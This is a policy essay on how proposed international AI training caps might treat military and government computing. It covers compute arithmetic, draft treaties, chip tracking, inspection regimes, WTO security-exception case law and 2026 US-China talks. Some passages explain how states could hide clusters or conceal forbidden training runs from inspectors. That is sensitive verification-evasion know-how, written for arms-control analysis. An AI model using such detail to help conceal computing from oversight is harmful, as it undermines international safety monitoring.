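# National-Security Exemptions for Military and Government Computing Under International Limits on AI Training

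## Training caps and how they would work

A training cap forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than a stated total amount of computation. Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would apply such a cap to every country, mostly because they fear that a company or government will build an AI system that nobody can control. No international cap is in force as of December 2026. If states negotiate one, they will have to decide how to treat the computers of their armed forces, intelligence agencies and national laboratories. Governments are reluctant to let foreigners inspect these facilities, and some older treaties exclude military activity. A national-security exemption is a treaty term that frees some of this computing from the cap, from inspection, or from both.

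An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. In a training run, developers set the parameters by passing huge quantities of data through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference and can run on far fewer chips.

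The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it. Each step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are large enough that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a million billion billion steps, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes a thousand times as many. FLOP measures the computation in a whole run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Because chips differ in speed, drafters often convert a cluster into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match it.

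### Why drafters count computation

Treaty writers would presumably prefer to ban dangerous AI systems directly, but nobody can reliably identify one before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set a low cap.

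The easiest time to intervene is before a model exists, while its developer still needs thousands of chips at once. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why testing finished models and banning those that fail may come too late. A leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model can run on only a few. Its parameters fit in about a terabyte of storage, if the top openly available models are a guide, and anyone with access can copy them. A state that had trained a dangerous model could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

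Chips are also suited to inspection because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, describes the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could monitor a supply chain this concentrated, but it could not monitor everyone who writes training software.

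The weakness of the method is that computation is only a proxy for ability, and the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps changing. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap in about two years, and at the fast end in about seven months. That range is too wide to predict how long a particular cap would last, but negotiating the rule might take longer than even two years.

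Better training methods could produce more capable models under the same cap. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would restrict research into such methods. The research restrictions could be hard to inspect because, as Barnett points out, states that keep foreigners out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Models can also gain ability by running for longer on each problem, which a training cap does not directly limit. Barnett offers the partial reassurance that doing this at a dangerous scale might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

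### The arithmetic of a training run

Anyone who knows what chips a site holds can calculate how large a run it could complete in a given time:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The third term is included because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For a large training run, 40% is a reasonable value to assume for this term.

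Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so plenty of firms and universities could buy that many. Nvidia rates the chip at about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 40% use the sum is:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

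10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Someone cheating with one small cluster would therefore need five years to reach the cap, and the model's design would be badly out of date by then. Training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 160 chips would need six months and 1,600 would need less than three weeks.

The five-year figure depends on the assumed numerical precision and the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed when they estimate what training runs cost. Under those assumptions, the same 16 chips reach 10^24 operations in about two years. A treaty would have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

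The draft also sets lower limits, which a small cluster would reach much sooner. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and 16 H100s would pass that threshold in eighteen days at the original 40% utilization. Further training of an existing model would have a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in six months. The 16-chip rule therefore helps enforce the outright ban reasonably well but does very little to enforce the lower limits, for which the parties would have to rely on honest declarations, informants and intelligence work.

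### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds, while the other four focus on verification and don't set a number. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, the proposals that specify thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

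| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster speed prohibited above | Cluster speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
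| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of cap determines which existing models could legally be trained again. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August. A 10^24 cap would prohibit training either model again. A 10^25 cap would allow both but prohibit a repeat of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took roughly 2 × 10^25. A 10^27 cap would allow all three. Aguirre's scheme and the one from Miotti and colleagues also require a license for runs between 10^25 FLOP and the cap, so a regulator could refuse a run far below the cap.

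Those two proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, whatever its owner does with it. Miotti and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100 chips at their rated speed, and Aguirre sets it at 10^20, or about 100,000 chips. At 40% use, a cluster at the lower ceiling would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would restrict any single cluster more than the cap on total compute. A cluster at the higher ceiling would reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months, so the cap on total compute would be the tighter limit.

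### Declaring chips and finding hidden ones

States would first declare how many AI chips are on their territory, of what type and where. In the scheme of Scher and colleagues, owners would then move every group of chips above the size limit into monitored sites, and the authorities would track each new chip from the factory until it is installed in one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access so that they could establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They could use tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power and network lines, and spot checks in which they rerun a piece of declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Monitoring devices inside the chips might later replace some of the visits. If a rival state still had doubts, the owner could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Most of the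 proposals also let one party demand a "challenge inspection" when it suspects another of having an undeclared site.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible for chips that inspectors know about. They do not consider law, commerce or sovereignty, which is a large omission for military sites. Their main worry is undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. They do not rule out that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 could stay hidden if its owner tried to conceal it. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure for satellite detection rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

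Military bases make this worse, because states already have reasons to hide their contents from rivals. Barnett raises the possibility that some governments hold large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centres and would be unwilling to include them in any tracking. Some might also stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming. Even a state that had moved all its chips into monitored sites would have to convince its rivals that none remained hidden on its bases.

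### Who owns the chips

The amount of computing an exemption covers depends on how much governments hold, and the public figures on that are poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues working with Epoch AI, provides the best series, with data on 500 machines. Companies held about 40% of the machines' combined performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, as the share held by governments and universities shrank. The United States had roughly 75% of the total and China 15%. However, the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and it would be likely to miss secret military clusters.

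A later Epoch AI count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, covers 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that more work would identify most of these and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Their breakdown has no separate figure for governments, so it can't be used to update the 2025 shares.

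The best-known government machines in the United States belong to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, simulates nuclear weapons and does other classified work. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, but almost 2,800 times the size of the cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. El Capitan could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois run machines of the same class, Frontier and Aurora, mainly for open science. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger system for Argonne, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

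China's closest counterparts are Sunway OceanLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, and Tianhe-3, designed by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Both use Chinese processors. Their operators did not enter them in the Top500, the usual international ranking, while El Capitan led it, and outsiders have had to estimate their speed from technical papers.

Counting only the chips a government owns also understates what it can use, because a state can reserve chips that a company owns. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including facilities for secret and top-secret work. Amazon will own those chips, so a survey of owners will list them under Amazon. The relevant total for an exemption is all government compute, meaning the AI chips that a state owns, operates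 or reserves. No public source gives a reliable figure for any major power.

### Where diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing, agreed to start a formal dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. A round of talks was due in November, and the two countries also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*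 that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan for the dialogue on November 10. The two governments would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. They made no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

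Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. There Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

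The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, covers how armed forces use AI systems and leaves both countries free to train military systems of any size. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A training cap would require the two governments to show each other where such chips are, but they have agreed to neither a cap nor the inspections it would need. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

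## Kinds of exemption

If the United States and China negotiated a cap on AI training, either might ask to exempt its military computing from the cap or from inspection. An exemption from the cap lets the exempt party lawfully train above it. An exemption from inspection leaves the cap in force but keeps inspectors out or limits their access. A treaty can grant one without the other. For example, inspectors might check that an exempt laboratory held no more than an agreed number of chips, but let it train whatever it liked on them. Or an intelligence agency might accept the cap but refuse to admit inspectors.

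### Refusing inspection

A state that is exempt only from inspection can often train above the cap anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could account for chip use. The owner of a data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the owner shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. The lowest proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP, which takes H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed about 700,000 chip-hours, or 80 chips working for a year. If a site closed to inspectors holds more than 80 of these chips, they can't rule out that it will break that cap within a year. Reaching a cap of 10^27 FLOP in a year would take 80,000 chips, and even the supercomputer El Capitan would need almost two years.

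Measurements taken outside a site don't establish whether it is complying with a training cap. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.25 × 10^26 operations a year at the same utilization. It could use them for one run far above a 10^24 cap or for 125 runs at the cap, and would consume about the same amount of electricity either way. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to distinguish kinds of work by power consumption when the owner is a state able to disguise the work.

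The legal difference still matters because insiders sometimes talk. If a defector brings out proof of a 10^26 run, the state has broken the treaty if it was exempt only from inspection, but not if it was exempt from the rule itself. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be generally effective. They would presumably work less well in a weapons laboratory, where talking to foreigners about the work is a serious crime.

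### Owner, place and purpose

An owner-based exemption exempts the computers of listed bodies, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies and national laboratories. Its scope depends on whether it covers computers that the state owns, operates or reserves. If it covers only computers that the state owns, it leaves out Amazon's secret data centres for US agencies. If it covers only computers that the state operates, it might leave out even the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, since a contractor runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. Extending the exemption to computers that the state reserves would cover both, but a government could then exempt any commercial cluster by renting it for the length of a training run.

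A place-based exemption covers all computing hardware at certain sites, regardless of who owns it. Other states can locate each site's boundary and monitor its entrances. A state could abuse the exemption by moving more chips onto a site or letting a commercial developer rent space on a base, so the agreement would have to fix the list of sites and limit the number of chips. If only part of a site is exempt, inspectors would also have to rely on the walls separating it from the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests checking that data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. A single training run can also span several sites, so drafters would have to decide whether it is exempt when only part of it takes place on a base.

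A purpose-based exemption covers training done for military or security purposes, regardless of where the computer is or who owns it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, excluding systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). Under *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, the Act still applies to systems with both military and civilian purposes. It also applies to a military system if someone later uses it for policing or humanitarian work.

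These refinements suit a law about selling and using AI, because a regulator can step in when the use changes. A training cap applies to the training run, which is over by then. If an army trains a 10^26 FLOP model to plan battles and the finance ministry later borrows it to plan budgets, nobody can reverse the run. Purpose is also hard to establish beforehand, since the data and code for a general-purpose model look much the same whether the customer is an army or a bank. Verfassungsblog predicts that national security will be difficult to separate from ordinary public security even within the European Union, which has shared courts.

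### Treaties that leave the state out

A treaty can achieve much the same result as a purpose-based exemption by covering only civilian AI, but this shifts the burden from the state doing the training to any government that objects. Under a purpose-based exemption, the cap covers every run, and a state that wants one released has to claim the exemption and perhaps give reasons. A civilian-only treaty doesn't cover military runs at all, so the state need not declare them or even admit that the machine exists. A government that objected to a run would first have to show that it was civilian, without any right to visit the site.

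A treaty can also exempt the state by failing to mention it. If governments promise only to stop companies and individuals from training above the cap, a government could argue that it never promised to restrain its own army. A treaty that binds the state directly covers the army even without mentioning it, because international law treats an army's acts as acts of its state. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees both not to conduct training runs above the cap and not to permit them by anyone in its jurisdiction.

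Military AI can be exempt under provisions that are not specific to the military. According to the European Commission, the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a system or model reaches the market, an exclusion that could cover a military model that is never marketed.

### Self-judging clauses

A self-judging clause lets a state decide for itself when its security interests release it from a duty. A withdrawal clause also lets a state act on its own judgement, but only by leaving the treaty. A state that invokes a self-judging clause remains a member and keeps whatever access to chips membership brings.

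The standard example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 agreement whose text is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its first two paragraphs correspond to the two exemptions in a training cap. Under paragraph (a), a country may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Under paragraph (b), it may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to fissionable materials, relates to arms traffic and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

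The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records that no WTO panel interpreted the article until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the emergency provision and argued that the panel then had no power to go further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not judge the question.

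The panel disagreed with both. It saw three ways to read the words "which it considers". On the narrowest reading, a state judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider one, it also judges what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it judges even whether a war or emergency exists. The panel rejected the widest reading because the listed conditions would not limit a state that could decide for itself whether they were met. It found support in the 1947 negotiations. The American delegation had considered and rejected a War Department proposal to let each member interpret the exception for itself. An American delegate then told the conference that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

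So the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found one. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel was much more lenient on the remaining points. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary from the day the ruling came out, sets out the test. A state has to define its security interests in good faith and can't relabel commercial interests as security ones. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state has to explain those interests. The measures themselves need only meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility", which Russia's did, so it won the case.

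Russia managed this while disclosing very little. It said it could not reveal certain information and described the emergency to the panel as a hypothetical, which the panel accepted because the events were public knowledge. Ukraine had objected that Russia should not be able to use its right to withhold information to escape its burden of proof. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has explicitly defined how that right relates to the burden of proof. This would matter more under a training cap than it did in a dispute over freight, because a secret training run would not be documented in a General Assembly resolution. If the state could both withhold the facts and claim the exemption, a tribunal might have no evidence with which to test whether the claim was plausible.

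Review also does not guarantee compliance. *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* (2023) reports that in December 2022 a WTO panel ruled against the United States in four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. In China's case, according to Third World Network, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) replied the same day that it did not intend to remove the tariffs and would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels".

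The United States then gave notice of an appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body could not hear it because WTO members had deadlocked over appointing new judges. The law firm Wiley, in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, judged that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States asks WTO members to adopt, as a binding interpretation of Article XXI, the reading that the 2019 panel rejected. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the proposal, under which each member would determine for itself both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. In December 2024, the Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation but stressed that a country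 harmed by a security measure could still seek "rebalancing", meaning compensation that leaves the measure in place. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this.

Neither remedy transfers well to AI training. The WTO's Russia panel was set up in March 2017 and reported in April 2019, while a forbidden training run can finish in weeks. A government that loses a trade case can lift its restrictions, but one that loses a case about training could keep copies of the model. Rebalancing would be worse if it let other states train above the cap too. Drafters who accept a self-judging clause could at least follow the GATT in limiting the clause to listed circumstances that other states can verify, such as a declared war.

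### Five hard cases

The table applies a simple version of each form to five cases. The owner-based clause exempts computers that armed forces, intelligence agencies or national laboratories own or operate. The place-based clause exempts a closed list of sites, including the weapons laboratories. The purpose-based clause exempts only training with no civilian purpose. The text that does not mention the state restricts only companies and individuals. "Capped" means that the run must stay under the limit.

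| Case | Owner | Place | Purpose | Civilian-only treaty | Silent about the state | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model on its own cluster under a defence contract | Capped | Capped, unless the cluster is on a listed site | Exempt, if the model has no civilian purpose | Exempt, if the run counts as military | Capped | Exempt if the state invokes it |
| A national laboratory trains a scientific model on a machine that also does weapons work | Exempt | Exempt | Capped | Capped | Open to dispute if a contractor runs the laboratory | Exempt if the state invokes it |
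| An army fine-tunes a commercial model on classified data, on its own computers | Exempt | Exempt, if the site is on the list | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the state invokes it |
| A nominally private Chinese firm trains a model for the armed forces | Capped on paper | Capped, unless the cluster is on a listed site | Exempt, if the model has no civilian purpose | Exempt, if the run counts as military | Capped on paper | Exempt if the state invokes it |
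| A military site only runs finished models | No training to cap | No training to cap | No training to cap | No training to cap | No training to cap | No training to cap |
| Can an outsider check the line? | Partly, from ownership records | Yes | No | No | Partly, from ownership records | Only that the state has invoked it |

The exemptions would apply in almost the same way to the American-style contractor and the Chinese firm, because their legal position is the same. The two differ in what outsiders can find out about their owners and contracts, though secret contracts exist in both countries. Under an owner-based clause, either government could exempt the training run from the cap by buying the cluster. Rivals might also have an incentive to call the Chinese firm military when they want to deny it chips, and private when they want the cap to apply to it.

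Purpose and ownership conflict most directly in the laboratory. A purpose-based clause would cap the scientific model, but the same chips can simulate a warhead in the morning and train the model in the afternoon, and only classified logs show which they did. Scher and colleagues ask parties to avoid housing AI chips with other computing hardware, partly so that inspectors can see what the AI chips are doing, but this separation doesn't help when a single chip does both jobs.

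Whether the army needs an exemption depends on how the treaty defines training. Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as a training run, so the army's fine-tuning would fall under their separate ceiling for further training of an existing model. The company that built the original model would remain under the cap either way. But if a treaty exempted the army's fine-tuning without setting a separate limit, the army could take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and train it with another 10^26, which would in effect create a new model.

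A site that only runs finished models needs no exemption from limits on training. Its operator may want an exemption from inspection, but then nobody outside could tell whether the site had started training. Scher and Thiergart suggest a fairly unintrusive way to show that it hasn't, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. This would work because, with the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their link to the outside is only fast enough for questions and answers. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but they could do this without seeing the code.

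If the 128 chips are H100s, though, they could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months, so under the lowest cap the groups would have to be smaller or the inspectors would need other checks. The same group would need more than six years to reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

A purpose test would probably exempt the fewest training runs if every state applied it honestly, but an outsider would have to read the contract, the training data and perhaps the plans for the model to check it. A site's boundary is much easier to check, so negotiators might settle on a list of exempt sites. Inspectors would still have to count the chips entering each site, because the exempt state could add 100,000 of them without changing the boundary.

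## What draft treaties and AI laws say about military systems

Researchers have drafted at least two complete treaties to cap AI training, and neither exempts armed forces. The AI rules governments have agreed on so far mostly exclude military systems. This is partly because those rules regulate the sale and use of AI, while the draft treaties regulate its creation. The bodies that made the existing rules also had less authority over defence than a new treaty could have.

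### A draft that names the military

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earlier and more explicit text. Its second article would require each state to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a compute threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban AI at or above human level for civilian or military purposes, regardless of how much computation it took. A government could not justify a banned system by showing that it was for national defence.

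A ban on "possession and use" goes further than a training cap. An army already running a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would have to give it up. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, and their own draft would let everyone, including armed forces, keep using them.

Miotti's draft is much vaguer about inspection. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a phrase the draft doesn't define, through a procedure that must allow others to detect secret facilities. But they would promise only to negotiate in good faith over admitting independent evaluators to their territory and creating an agency to check compliance. A state could ratify the treaty, accept that its army was under the cap, and then insist in those talks that evaluators stay off its bases. Reports of suspected dangerous systems would go to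 the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto a response.

### An exception for one international laboratory

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion policy paper, exempts only a new body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), from the training cap of 10^24 FLOP, so no national military could use the exemption. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the consortium as a single, heavily guarded research site cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build more capable ones only if that worked.

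The draft treaty has no such exception. But it would assign a future agency to research highly powerful AI systems, and let the agency lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. Miotti doesn't explain how the agency could do this research while the cap applied to everyone.

Critics of the MAGIC exception argue that it undercuts the reason for having a cap. If nobody knows how to control a system above the cap, an international consortium doesn't either. They also see a dilemma in where to set the cap. If it is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either.

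The point about danger seems too strong, because Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single project that, with no competitors, could move slowly and stop when it found a problem. The political worry is harder to answer. Once a treaty allows a sufficiently careful body to exceed the cap, a weapons laboratory can apply for the same status, since it already has guards, security clearances and isolated networks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large programme can keep its secrets.

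The proposal's enforcement method would also reach companies more easily than governments. Each member state would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above the limit. The proposal treats this as needing no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' runs. That might work for a company that rents its chips, but it would not affect El Capitan, which the US government owns. The proposal adds controls on the chip supply and leaves the states to verify one another's enforcement, so checking military machines would depend mostly on arrangements it doesn't specify.

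### No exemption, but lighter inspection

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits each party's own training and has no military exemption. Its definitions don't exclude military or classified computers. The chip rules apply to any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The text lists "every supercomputer" as an example, so El Capitan and its Chinese counterparts would count even if they only simulated warheads.

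The resulting duties would be awkward for armed forces, and a navy could hardly meet them for 20 H100-equivalents aboard a ship. Each state would have to register its clusters with a new Coalition Technical Body within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and any available serial numbers. Moving any AI chips would normally require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

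The draft also treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the purpose. An army that trained a 10^25 FLOP model without authorisation to plan supply routes would be treated the same as a company that openly set out to build superintelligence.

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The state would first have to submit the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. At the 40% utilization used earlier, El Capitan would reach 10^22 FLOP in about ten minutes, so almost any serious training on such a machine would need this approval.

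Suppose an army wants to fine-tune a commercial model on classified reports and expects to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The technical body's staff would be entitled to look at the reports. Scher and colleagues' notes list classified data among the things that the access rules should protect. Staff could read the data at the training site under supervision, a log would record their access, and they could not take away any storage device. But the body could refuse the run if the army didn't show it enough. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and at the end.

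The technical body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. France, for example, might reasonably conclude that showing a secret to the body's staff meant showing it to Washington and Beijing. I expect most defence ministries would keep their training below 10^22 FLOP where they could, or look for another way round the rule.

A military exemption might be possible under the fourth paragraph of the draft treaty's article on training, which lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These exceptions can cover training above 10^24 FLOP, with oversight. Military projects aren't on the list, but they could qualify if the director-general considered them safe. An air force could argue that a model for recognising incoming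 missiles is as narrow as one for recognising tumours. The United States and China could each veto the other's request, but they could also agree to approve each other's projects, which would give both a military exemption in practice without amending the treaty.

The article on verification contains the clearest concession to military secrecy. The technical body would vary its methods according to how likely a site was to be used for AI and how sensitive it was for national security. At sensitive sites, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automated measurements to compensate. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which would exceed the 16-chip limit while doing work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues still want proof that these sites are not doing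 dangerous AI work. They admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

This is a limited exemption from inspection, and another paragraph of the same article narrows it further. If the technical body concludes that its methods can't give enough assurance about a site, the owner must keep the AI chips there switched off. An intelligence agency could therefore bargain over how inspectors checked its computers, but it couldn't refuse the checks and keep the computers running.

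The automated methods aren't ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips with monitoring robust enough to resist covert tampering by a state would take another two to five years to develop, and longer to install. Until then, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access, which is what a military site would most want to avoid. For the first few years, the technical body would have to either accept weak evidence from these sites or order them to shut down. A new organisation would find it very hard to make the American or Chinese armed forces shut down their computers, especially since either government could veto its decisions.

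### Secret sites and people who talk

The same draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites and doesn't exclude military bases. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and during that time officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The host country would have a say in choosing the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement. However, the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block inspections of its own bases.

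Scher and colleagues rely partly on sales records to find secret programmes, because they expect that even a classified programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some stage. That seems likely for American agencies, which can buy from Nvidia or AMD. It seems less likely for China, since the same paper estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

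The draft treaty also relies on informants. Its whistleblower protections cover public officials and contractors, and they forbid dismissal, criminal charges and imprisonment. Other parties would offer informants asylum. The protections make no exception for people who reveal classified information. If a technician at an American weapons laboratory reported a secret training run to the technical body in good faith, the United States would have promised not to prosecute, and it would probably have to change its secrecy laws to comply.

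Withdrawing from the treaty would not exempt military computers either. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, which is standard language in arms-control agreements. But during those months it would have to place its covered clusters under control approved by the treaty's executive council, or make them permanently inoperable. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power giving up its largest AI computers when it felt threatened, although the requirement follows from the drafters' view that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence.

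### Proposals for civilian AI

Other researchers avoid these problems by leaving the armed forces out of their proposals. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of individual companies. A country would qualify by regulating AI developers to an international standard. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and deny them specialised chips.

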